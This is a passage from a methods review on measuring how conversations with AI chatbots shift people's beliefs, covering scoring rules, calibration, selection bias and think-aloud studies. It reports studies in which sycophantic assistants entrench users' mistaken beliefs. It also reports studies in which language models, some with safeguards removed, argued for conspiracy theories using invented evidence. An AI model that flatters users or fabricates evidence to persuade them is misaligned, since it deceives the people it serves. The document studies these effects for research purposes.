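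A different problem occurs at the top of the scale, where a person who starts at 97% can rise by only 3 points, however much more convinced they become. In a study by Kovach and colleagues, participants gave a probability, an AI then said whether the person in a photograph was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. Among those who had first given at least 90%, the average change was 0.8 points when the AI agreed, while the average fell from 97.6% to 77.6% when it disagreed. An analyst who looked only at these people might conclude that AI can weaken strong beliefs but not strengthen them, even though the scale left almost no room for an increase.

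Lack of room on the scale only partly explains this. After the AI said "over 21", the average change was indistinguishable from zero even among people who had started just above about 62%, who still had plenty of room to move up. They apparently learned little from a bare verdict they already agreed with. An assistant that gives reasons might have more effect.

Converting probabilities to odds makes changes near the ceiling easier to see. A rise from 90% to 99% is 9 points, but the odds go from 9:1 to 99:1, an elevenfold increase. The same increase would take a person from 50% to about 92%. But the conversion also exaggerates rounding near the ends of the scale, and it fails at 100%, where the odds are infinite. It is better to choose statements that few people are almost certain about at the start.

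### A penalty that rewards the truth

Suppose Colin privately thinks the chance is 70%. He might report 100% to sound decisive, or 50% to avoid looking foolish. A proper scoring rule is a payment or penalty that gives him the best expected result if he reports 70%. The best-known example is the quadratic rule. If *r* is his report as a fraction, he loses (1 − *r*)² if the statement is true and *r*² if it is false. If *p* is his true confidence, he can expect to lose:

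***p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)**

Both sides expand to *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*. Colin can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects his own uncertainty. He can only reduce (*r* − *p*)², which is zero when he reports exactly what he believes. If his true confidence is 0.7, he expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 (0.09 + 0.21) by reporting 1.0.

Without the squares, the penalty would be the distance between the report and the truth, which is 1 − *r* for a true statement and *r* for a false one. Colin would then expect to lose 0.42 by reporting his actual confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1.0, so he would have an incentive to exaggerate. The average quadratic penalty over many statements is called the Brier score, and researchers also use it to grade the confidence of AI models, as in *ConfidenceBench* (2026).

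### Paying in chances of a prize

If the researcher turns the penalty into money, people who dislike risk have a reason to move their reports towards 0.5, where they lose the same amount whatever the answer. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) removes this reason by offering a chance at a fixed prize instead. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the person wins if their penalty is smaller than that number. The penalty therefore changes only the chance of winning. Because people either win the prize or get nothing, they should want the highest chance of winning, however they feel about risk.

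The table shows Colin's chances if his true confidence is 70%.

| Report | Chance of the prize if the statement is true | Chance if it is false | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Honesty is best, but only just. By reporting 80% instead of 70%, Colin gives up a single percentage point.

The rule also assumes that the prize is worth the same to people whichever answer is true. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this assumption as perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying for beliefs. A worker who estimates the chance of losing their job may value the money more if they lose the job. And someone who enjoys insisting that the moon landing was faked may accept a chance of winning a small prize that is a few percentage points lower in order to keep insisting.

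### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarised rule on a question with a known right answer. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that the computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 20%, then asked them to report it. A correct report gave them the best chance of winning an $8 prize. All the students were told that honest answers maximised their chances, and one group of about 60 also saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report.

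In the group that saw the chances, 41.5% of reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% in a group that did not. Almost all of the difference came from cases where the true probability was not 50%. In those cases, the error rates were 52.8% for the group that saw the chances and 20.3% for the group that did not. Many of the additional wrong reports were between the true probability and 50%. The chances in the table above may explain this. If Colin believes 80% but reports 70%, his chance of the prize falls from 96% to 91% if he is right and rises from 36% to 51% if he is wrong. That looks worthwhile, but it lowers his overall chance from 84% to 83%. Some students wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

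Another group began without the details but saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Because this rise occurred within one group, differences between groups are unlikely to explain the result. A calculator showing the overall chance of winning reduced the error rate to 32.5%, still well above the rate without details. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms that reports were pulled toward the centre, but it reanalyses the original data, so it checks the analysis without repeating the experiment.

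A pull towards 50% would be especially harmful in a study of hardening. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports moved about 15% of the way to the centre when the true figure was 30% or 70%, and about 29% of the way when it was 20% or 80%. If the same were true of beliefs about antibiotics, someone whose confidence rose from 70% to 80% would report a rise from about 67% to 71%, less than half of the real increase.

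Researchers can pay people for truthful reports without explaining how the payment is calculated. Kovach and colleagues told participants that truthful reports gave them the best chance of a $6 bonus, and offered the details only at the end. Danz and colleagues found few errors with this approach but are uneasy about it, because if a payment rule works only when people don't understand it, the rule itself isn't motivating them to be truthful. Only one of the 60 students in their group without details asked to see them.

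Healy suggests a list of choices instead. In each row, the person chooses between getting $10 if the statement is true and getting $10 with a stated probability, which rises from row to row. Someone who switches from the first option to the second at around 70% has revealed that they are about 70% confident in the statement. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision, for example only whether the person's confidence is above some threshold, so that a dishonest answer costs the person more money.

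### When plain questions are enough

Payment may not be worth the trouble in a short online study. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that the binarised rule took people more time and effort than simply being asked, and produced larger errors. A second paid method also reduced accuracy, though by less. Older laboratory studies cited by Danz and colleagues favoured payment, so whether it helps may depend on the setting and on how much the researchers explain. The urn tests also involve probabilities that participants have no reason to hide, so payment could still help where people want to look decisive or loyal to their side.

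Asking people how confident they are, without paying them for truthful answers, is usually enough when the aim is to compare the average shift in two randomly assigned groups. If everybody overstates their confidence by 5 points both before and after the conversation, the overstatement cancels out. Researchers have a better reason to pay if they suspect that one chatbot makes people more eager to appear confident than the other does, because the overstatement would then distort the comparison.

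Researchers can't pay people for accuracy on questions with no right answer, such as whether a four-day working week is desirable, so they have to ask without that incentive. Where possible, they can instead ask for a factual prediction about the policy's effects, such as the probability that output at a named company will fall during a trial, and pay for accuracy once the result is known. But a person can change their mind about output without changing their mind about the policy.

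Paying for correct answers is a poor way to measure belief in conspiracy theories, even when the researcher is satisfied that the theory is false. A participant who believes the moon landing was faked will expect the researcher to mark that answer wrong. Payment then rewards the participant for guessing which answer the researcher will accept. This creates a demand effect with a financial incentive behind it, so an unpaid question is the better choice.

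Paying people to report their confidence accurately can also change the answers they give, as Pęski and Stewart (2025) show in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*. If a quiz asks for an answer and then pays people for accurately reporting the chance that it is right, a person can pick an obviously wrong answer, report 0%, and collect the full payment for confidence. This encourages deliberate mistakes unless the quiz also pays enough for correct answers. True-or-false statements avoid the problem because the researcher can ask only for the probability that the statement is true.

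### Calibration

A person is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the statements to which they give a probability of 70% are true, and likewise for every other probability. Someone can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers, for example by answering 50% to every question in a true-or-false quiz where half the statements are true, but those answers give the researcher no information.

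The simplest check compares average confidence with the share of correct answers. A rating below 50% first becomes confidence in the opposite answer, so 20% for "true" counts as 80% for "false". The invented figures below describe people who take a quiz before and after talking to one of two assistants. For simplicity, everyone in a given row has the same confidence in every answer.

| | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Average quadratic penalty |
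|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 0.24 |
| After assistant A | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 0.30 |
| After assistant B | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 0.16 |

Both assistants raised confidence by 20 points, but the people who talked to A had learned nothing, while those who talked to B had learned enough to justify the increase. A study that measured only confidence would rate the assistants the same, and one that counted only correct answers would miss the harm A did. Checking calibration requires a set of statements. From Colin's single belief about antibiotics, a researcher can tell that he moved further from the truth but not whether he is badly calibrated in general.

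The choice of questions can distort the comparison between confidence and accuracy. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed quiz questions with human or AI persuaders. On the final questions, confidence fell from 90% to 78% and accuracy rose from 50% to 61%, so overconfidence shrank from 40 points to 17. But the researchers had selected questions that people got wrong half the time, which helps explain why participants looked so overconfident at the start.

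Few studies from 2025 and 2026 paid people for probability reports, or scored those reports, when testing AI advice, and in the clearest examples people judged images rather than conversing with an AI. In Kovach and colleagues' study of faces, people's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after they saw the AI's verdict. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most people would have done better by copying it. The sessions cost about $10 per person for 160 pairs of ratings, or around 6 cents a pair, but each pair took seconds and involved no chat.

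The study of blood cells paid people according to their Brier score on a final test, which they took without AI after practising with a program that was about 94% accurate. During practice, one group saw cautious probabilities from the program, another saw probabilities adjusted to match its high accuracy, and the rest saw only its verdicts. Calibration improved only in the group that saw cautious probabilities, with the error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (zero is perfect). Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in every group. People had picked up the program's general level of caution without learning which cells were hard to judge. The caution helped these novices because they were overconfident to begin with, but the result shows that an AI can change people's confidence without changing their knowledge.

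People may also follow a model further than its accuracy warrants. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), the average probability people gave to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75 after they talked with a language model. The probability they gave to the model's guess rose more, from 0.53 to 0.81.

### How detail and tone change belief

Wu and colleagues tested whether the way an AI writes affects how much people change their views, in a preregistered experiment with 304 American adults. Each person rated 24 statements on a scale from 0 to 100, read a prewritten AI response to each, and rated the statement again. Twelve were factual claims taken from people's online searches, and the AI's responses to these were always correct, though participants didn't know that. The other twelve were opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI supported the participant's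 view on half of these and opposed it on the rest.

The responses came in six versions, which combined two levels of detail with three tones. Less detailed responses had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, and detailed ones had two or more of each. The tone was hedged ("It is not clear"), neutral, or emphatic ("Undoubtedly"). A language model added the hedges and emphasis to the neutral text without changing its content. Each person saw every version twice in each task.

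To compute the two measures, the researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so that *x* runs from −50 to 50 and its sign shows which side the person is on. With *a* as +1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it:

**shift = *a* × (*x* after − *x* before)**

**switch = 1 if *x* changed sign, otherwise 0**

If an AI tells Marta that antibiotics do not shorten colds and her confidence that they do falls from 65 to 35, *x* goes from 15 to −15. Her shift is −1 × (−30), or +30, and she has switched sides. Colin's shift is also +30 if the AI agreed with him.

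On the factual claims, the share of people on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and the mean shift was 15.4 points. On the opinions it was 10.9. More detail increased both the shift, by an estimated 3.7 points, and the likelihood of a switch. Tone affected the two measures differently:

| Tone | Mean shift towards the AI | Switches compared with the hedged tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | – |
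| Neutral | 15.6 | More |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | No detectable difference |

Wu and colleagues found that emphatic language shifted people's beliefs more than hedged language did, an effect they would have missed if they had counted only switches. They suggest that very assertive wording may strengthen or weaken a belief without overturning it. That is plausible, but the experiment compared the emphatic and neutral tones only with the hedged one, so it does not establish that emphatic answers cause fewer switches than neutral ones.

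The average shift of 15 points combines many small adjustments with a few reversals, and counting switches separates the two. Most shifts were between 0 and 25 points, with a smaller cluster near 50 from people who had changed sides. Across all responses, people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases and moved towards it without switching in 9.0%. The most common outcome, at 28.7%, was that the AI agreed with someone and they became more confident, which a count of switches would miss.

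In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position. Some had misread it, as participants misidentified the AI's side about one time in ten. When the researchers used the side that people thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12.2%. Researchers who measure shifts towards an AI should therefore ask participants which side they thought it took.

The comparisons between tones are fairly reliable because every participant saw all the tones in random order. The raw shifts are less reliable because no control group rated the statements twice without reading anything. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. If they counted answers given after the AI's response, they removed some of the people the response had failed to persuade. Participants also read finished answers that they couldn't question or steer.

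The people who grew more confident when the AI agreed with them resemble Colin, but on the factual claims the AI was always right, so they were right too and their greater confidence was an improvement. To learn whether an assistant can also make people more confident in a false belief, researchers need one that sometimes agrees with people who are wrong.

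## Testing whether a mistaken belief has hardened

To test for entrenchment, researchers need people who start out wrong and at least three ratings from each. The first two show whether the conversation made people surer of their error, and the third, taken after a correction, shows whether it made the error harder to correct. Counting what Wu and colleagues call "reinforcement", where people grow surer after an AI agrees with them, isn't enough because it includes people who were right.

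### The test step by step

The researchers first ask people how confident they are in a false statement, such as "antibiotics shorten a cold", and keep those who answer above 50%. They randomly assign these people to discuss colds with the assistant or to have a control conversation about something else. Everyone then rates their confidence again, reads the same correction, and rates their confidence a third time. The invented averages below show how to read the results.

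| Group | Before the chat | After the chat | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 72 | 80 | 50 |
| Control | 72 | 70 | 30 |

The conversation raised confidence in the error by 10 points (8 − (−2)). After the correction, the gap between the groups was 20 points. The assistant group's confidence fell by 30 points and the control group's by 40. The smaller drop could mean that the assistant group resisted the correction, but they were also surer when they read it, and a surer person who takes a correction just as seriously will still end up more confident.

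Odds can separate the two explanations. For simplicity, suppose everyone in a group gave the group's average rating. The correction moved the control group's odds from 70:30 to 30:70, dividing them by about 5.4. Dividing the assistant group's starting odds of 80:20 by the same amount gives a rating of about 42%, but that group ended at 50%. So about 12 points of the final 20-point gap between the groups come from the assistant group's greater confidence before the correction, and the other 8 from its giving the correction less weight.

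Who delivers the correction also matters. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. When people thought they were talking to an AI, they argued back less, apparently because they didn't expect to persuade it, and it persuaded them more. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for their own view. When the researchers said that the AI could be persuaded, people argued more and its advantage shrank. A study that uses a chatbot to deliver the correction may therefore make mistaken beliefs look easier to correct than they would be in an argument with a friend.

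### What selecting confident people does to the result

Firmly held false beliefs are the most worrying, so a researcher might admit only people who are very confident in the false statement. Suppose ratings average 60 among everyone who answers, the correlation between repeated ratings is 0.89, and the people admitted average 88. Regression to the mean alone would lower their average second rating to 60 + 0.89 × 28, or about 85. If the assistant hardened their belief by 3 points, a study without a control group would show no change.

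Subtracting the control group's shift removes this bias, but not when a researcher compares confident people with unsure people inside the assistant group. Confidence will tend to fall among the confident and rise among the very doubtful, so it will look as if the chat had moderated everyone's views.

A simple remedy is to ask the first question twice, in slightly different words and some minutes apart. The researcher uses one answer to decide who enters the study and the other as the starting rating, so a chance error that helped someone get admitted doesn't carry over into the starting rating. This works only if the errors in the two answers are independent, which they won't be if people remember their first answer and repeat it.

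### How true examples can entrench an error

In the model by Batista and Griffiths described earlier, true examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis are enough to harden an error. Suppose a user gives a 60% chance to the claim that antibiotics shorten a cold, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The assistant describes a man who took antibiotics and felt well in four days. The user thinks so quick a recovery is twice as likely if antibiotics work, so by Bayes' rule the odds double. Two more stories like it double them twice more:

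**1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, and 12 / (12 + 1) ≈ 0.92**

Each story doubles the user's odds, taking the user from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. All three stories may be true, because colds clear up by themselves. The mistake is doubling the odds, which would be right only if the assistant had picked patients at random. An assistant looking for stories that fit the user's idea could find three quick recoveries whether or not antibiotics work. The stories are then equally likely either way, and the user should stay at 60%. A fair sample would probably have included people who took antibiotics and coughed for two weeks. If one story doubled the odds and two halved them, the user would end at 43%.

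In the full model the examples vary in strength, and hearing more of them makes matters worse. After *n* examples, the user's belief in any hypothesis *h* is proportional to:

***p*(*h*) × *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*d*₂ | *h*) × … × *p*(*d*ₙ | *h*)**

Here *p*(*h*) is the user's initial belief in the hypothesis, and each further term is the probability of one example if the hypothesis is true. If the examples come from the world, this product eventually becomes largest for the hypothesis that best predicts the world. But if they come from the user's own hypothesis, it eventually becomes largest for that hypothesis, even if it is false. This happens even though the user in the model has no confirmation bias and isn't trying to defend a belief.

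### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with the number game described earlier, in which people start from 2-4-6 and the hidden rule is "all even". In each of three rounds, people saw three numbers, wrote down the rule they had in mind and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and each person used one of five versions. The table shows four.

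| Version | Numbers it showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Its own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Confirming | Fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Disconfirming | Broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The fifth version was told to praise people's thinking but not which numbers to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. In every version that controlled the numbers, the examples obeyed the true rule. For instance, the disconfirming version might show 2-8-14 to someone who guessed "goes up by two".

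The unmodified chatbot had a small effect on confidence, a rise of 5.4 points (*d* = 0.24 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.43). This did not differ significantly from the confirming version's effect. Batista and Griffiths call the two effects statistically equivalent, but their test counted any difference of up to 11.3 points as equivalent, twice the unmodified chatbot's whole effect. The test therefore rules out a large difference but not a moderate one.

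People rated their confidence in whatever rule they had in mind at the time, so the changes in confidence are not strictly belief shifts. A drop of 56.8 points may be the difference between a firm first guess and a tentative third one. The comparison closest to entrenchment covers only people who never found the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one, so those who had seen confirming examples ended up more confident in a wrong rule than before. Looking only at people who failed is also a form of selection, since different people failed with each version. That selection can't explain much of the gap, which was about as large (30 points) when the researchers included everybody.

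In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Perhaps people in the random group gave up when the numbers kept contradicting what they believed. But even if none of the dropouts had changed their confidence, that group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

The experiment covers only the first half of the entrenchment test, because nobody told the participants the rule afterwards and asked them again. The participants also had little at stake. Batista and Griffiths point out that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift than a guess about numbers. But they add that developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects, which could make the effect stronger.

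### Conviction of being in the right

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on quarrels, which matter more to people than number rules. Two of the experiments used imagined dilemmas and a single reply, as described earlier. Users of a Reddit forum had judged the person in each dilemma to be in the wrong, and their judgment served as the human consensus. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical AI over eight rounds. To help them recall a conflict, the researchers listed four common kinds, chosen to be ambiguous and fairly minor.

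People then rated how far they were in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were higher with the sycophantic AI in all three experiments, by 2.04 and 1.53 points for the imagined dilemmas and by 1.04 points for the real conflicts. Neither a warm, human style nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a detectable difference to this effect, even though people trusted "human" replies more. This is consistent with Tomaino's results, because people here read one message and couldn't answer it, and in Tomaino's experiments the AI also lost its advantage over a human when people couldn't reply.

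The experiments compare a sycophantic AI with a critical one, using ratings taken after the conversation. A one-point gap could mean that the sycophantic AI hardened people's views, that the critical one softened them, or both. The researchers did not include a neutral version to distinguish these because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Asking people before the conversation how right they felt would have shown which group's views changed.

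It is also hard to say how many of these people became more mistaken. Outsiders had judged who was right in the imagined dilemmas, but the participants had no history with the other person and no pride to protect. People cared about their real conflicts, but nobody had judged who was right in them. Independent readers could judge each participant's account of a real conflict, though they would hear only one side.

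In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, 31 participants discussed three moral dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, one that only held back its objections, or a neutral one that did neither. The sycophantic replies made people more confident in their decisions and reduced open-minded thinking. This suggests that sycophancy can harden views, not just fail to soften them, but the sample is small and moral dilemmas lack an agreed answer.

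### How much error survives a correction

The best evidence on the correction step comes from four experiments in which researchers deliberately misled people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

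For the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. Among the people it had misled, belief dropped by 19.2 points after they learned of the deception and a second AI rebutted each false claim from their conversation. The second experiment repeated this with the ordinary GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracies just as readily, and the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points.

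| Model | After arguing for the theory | After the correction | After arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

All the figures are changes from people's first ratings. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99% after the AI presented invented evidence, and ended at 10%.

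In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the correction would presumably have lowered belief even among people whom nobody had misled. The error that survived should therefore be measured against people who received only the correction, not against the starting level. No group received the correction alone, but the people who heard only arguments against the theory are a rough substitute. In the first experiment they finished 12.1 points below their starting level, while the people who were misled and then corrected finished 5.8 points below theirs. In the second experiment the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. This comparison suggests that about 6 to 10 points of error survived. Costello and colleagues conclude instead that the correction more than undid the damage, because they compare people's final belief with their starting level.

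That estimate is only suggestive, because the conversations differed. The AI that argued against a theory could attack all of it, while the correction dealt with particular false claims. A proper test would include a control group that chatted about something else and then received the same correction. Costello and colleagues left out a control conversation because similar earlier studies had found almost no change in belief after one. That is a fair reason to omit it for the second rating, but not for the third.

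The correction also had advantages that a doctor correcting Colin would lack. It came straight after the chat, before people had repeated their new belief to anyone or acted on it. People also learned from it that the AI had lied, which gave them a good reason to discard what they had heard.

If an assistant makes only true statements, there are no false claims to retract later. In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief rose by 4.6 points when it argued for the theory, about a third of the earlier effect, and still fell by 11.0 points when it argued against it. The rise was smaller partly because the model didn't promote the theory at all in 14.8% of cases. Often it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the ordinary model's.

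Costello and colleagues afterward looked at the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. In the first two experiments, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in these conversations. The AI could mislead by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the assistant in Batista and Griffiths's model misleads by choosing its examples. Correcting that kind of error requires supplying what the assistant left out. Colin, for example, would need to hear about the people who recovered just as fast without antibiotics.

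These experiments don't test entrenchment, because participants began close to 50. Costello and colleagues chose unsure people to compare persuasion in both directions fairly, since believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The results show how an AI can give people a false belief and how well an immediate correction removes it. A belief held for years may respond differently, and Costello and colleagues list studying the entrenchment of existing believers as a next step.

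### Private belief and public posts

The fourth experiment also measured what people would tell others. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it, from 0 to 100. Five language models rated whether each post argued for or against the theory, and the researchers checked these ratings against human ones. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. Each participant talked to one of four models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence.

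Three of the four models increased belief in the conspiracy theories they promoted, Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

People's willingness to post changed much less than their beliefs. Costello and colleagues counted someone as willing to post if they rated their likelihood of posting above 50. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models argued against the theory, the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2.

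The posts would have been a poor substitute for asking people what they believed when testing for a hardened error, because a researcher who looked only at them would have concluded that promoting conspiracies hardly works. People may have been more cautious in public because they feared looking foolish, or because they weren't sure enough of a belief they had acquired ten minutes earlier. Changes in belief and changes in posting were only moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.41). Arguments against a theory also made people less inclined to spread it even where their belief in it hadn't fallen.

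### A test that needs no right answer

The tests so far require someone to establish who is wrong, which nobody can do for the four-day week. There is another test that doesn't require this. If Colin could predict tonight that a chat tomorrow would leave him surer about antibiotics, he ought to be surer already. A rational person may expect to change their mind but can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Suppose someone is 60% confident and thinks the next piece of evidence is equally likely to take them to 90% or to 30%. The average of the two is 60%. In general:

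**expected belief after the evidence = belief before it**

The average here runs over everything the person thinks the evidence might show. Economists and statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If it holds for many people and many statements, their starting views should not predict which way they move. A researcher can check this with a regression:

**shift = *a* + *b* × (first rating − 50)**

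The number *a* measures any general drift, such as persuasion towards one side. The slope *b* shows whether people move further in the direction they already lean. If *b* is 0.1 and *a* is zero, someone at 80 tends to move to 83 and someone at 20 to 17. In the earlier example of a sycophantic assistant, where half the users went from 70 to 85 and the other half from 30 to 15, *b* is 0.75 even though the average shift is zero.

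Measurement noise pushes the slope the other way. If someone's first rating comes out 5 points too high by chance, that error raises the first rating by 5 and lowers the shift by 5, so high ratings tend to go with falls. Let λ be the share of the variance in first ratings that reflects real differences between people. If the noise in each rating is independent:

**measured *b* = λ × true *b* − (1 − λ)**

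Suppose real beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has one of 7. Then λ is 400/449, or 0.89. An assistant that changes nothing will produce a slope of −0.11. One that hardens views with a true slope of 0.10 will produce a measured slope of −0.02, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it doesn't harden them. The researcher can correct for this by running the same regression in a control group, where the slope will be −0.11. The difference between the two slopes, 0.09, is close to the true value. Taking a second starting rating also works, because the researcher can calculate the shift from one rating and predict it from the other, whose errors don't affect the shift.

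A positive slope doesn't prove harm. The rule describes what a person expects from their own point of view, and people's starting confidence may be off. A good assistant will make overly cautious people surer of things they already suspected, which produces a positive slope, and make overconfident people less sure, which produces a negative one. If all the statements are false, an assistant that teaches the truth will lower high ratings the most, which could hide hardening elsewhere. The test is better for finding topics or models that deserve a closer look than for settling whether anyone is mistaken.

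The test can also miss the kind of sycophancy that Batista and Griffiths describe. Their proof that average belief doesn't change assumes that users mention each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Among people who are 60% confident that antibiotics work, 60% ask about them working and 40% ask about them failing. The assistant confirms whichever view each person mentions, so their beliefs move in opposite directions, but the average stays at 60% and the slope is zero. If people always mention the view they favour, as Colin did, the slope is positive and the test detects the sycophancy. Researchers can cover both cases by also predicting the shift from the view each person voiced in their first message. A rational person's shift should not be predictable from that either, since they already knew what they were going to ask.

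Comparisons with Bayes' rule are easier to run on models than on people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times and average out the noise, and the model won't remember its earlier answers. Batista and Griffiths cite 2025 work by Atwell and colleagues, who found that language models move their beliefs further towards a user's view than rational inference allows. But this result concerns the assistant's beliefs and doesn't directly show whether the user became surer.

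Evidence from people is less direct. Conlon and Schwardmann effectively tested whether starting views predict later movement by measuring the gap between people with opposite leanings, which narrowed. But they studied choices, to which the rule about probabilities doesn't strictly apply. Naveed and Fain found that people's opinions on policy moved away from the neutral point of the scale in 28.3% of discussions with the unmodified model and 19.0% of those with a version told to put accuracy first. Opinions moved about equally often with both, so three-quarters of the movements were towards a stronger opinion with the unmodified model, compared with about half with the other version.

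This pattern didn't show up in average confidence, which rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale across all the discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. There was no control group that thought about the same topics without an AI. The strongly sycophantic version didn't harden opinions more than the unmodified one. Opinions grew stronger in 26.4% of its discussions. People lost confidence in 9.7% of them, compared with 3.6% for the unmodified model. The unmodified model may have hardened opinions at least as much because it was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test.

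The counts of strengthened opinions are descriptive and concern attitudes. They also include people who started exactly at neutral, for whom any movement counts as strengthening. Random assignment should have spread these people evenly across the four versions, so comparing the versions is more informative than the percentages.

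## Having people think aloud while they chat

Ratings taken before and after a chat can show that a user became 30 points more certain, but not which sentence caused the change. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of trust in AI systems, ratings tracked how participants' trust changed but not what they were responding to, so the researchers also used what participants said as they worked.

A think-aloud recording can help fill this gap. If Colin mutters "so they do give people these" while reading the second sentence of a reply, the researcher knows what he was reading when he seemed to accept the idea. The recording also shows whether he looked anything up. But thinking aloud may change what he thinks, and he may not know what changed his mind.

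### Voicing a thought and explaining it

The standard theory of thinking aloud comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argue that people can report whatever they are attending to at the moment, and that the effect of reporting on their thinking depends on how much extra work it takes.

| Level | What the person reports | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
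| 1 | Words already in mind | "Sinus infection, that's like a cold" | None |
| 2 | An image or feeling, put into words | "I can see the pills in the bathroom cabinet" | Slower thinking |
| 3 | A reason or description worked out for the listener | "I trust this because it sounds like my doctor" | Thinking may take a different course |

Thinking aloud in the strict sense covers Levels 1 and 2. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people who thought aloud while learning to tell figures apart took about 50% longer than people who worked silently, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how many problems they solved. In another, people who had to give a reason for each move in a puzzle found solutions with fewer moves.

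Better puzzle-solving doesn't help a researcher learn what an ordinary chat does to beliefs. If someone asked Colin for a reason after every reply, he might build a case for antibiotics that he wouldn't otherwise have made, or notice that he has no case. In the conspiracy study, it mattered little whether people rated their theory before or after giving their evidence for it, but they gave that evidence only once, before the chat.

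Thinking aloud in a conversation usually changes how the other person responds. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of a chess player who talks through a plan in front of the opponent. A typed chat avoids this problem because the assistant receives only what the participant types. In a voice chat, the microphone would also pick up the participant's spoken thoughts.

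### During the chat or over a replay

The researcher can instead let Colin chat in silence and then go back through the transcript with him. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics, used this method. While each participant exchanged five to ten messages with the assistant, the moderator kept silent and noted moments to return to. The moderator then scrolled back through the transcript, stopping at predetermined types of moments to ask questions such as "What did you think when this appeared?"

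If users comment on a replay of their chat instead of thinking aloud during it, their comments can't affect the conversation, but they may misremember what they thought. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students report their thoughts either while solving a problem or immediately afterwards. The later reports showed substantial forgetting or invention on all four kinds of task. Those students had to remember only a single short problem. After a ten-minute chat, a user would have more to forget and would also know how the conversation ended.

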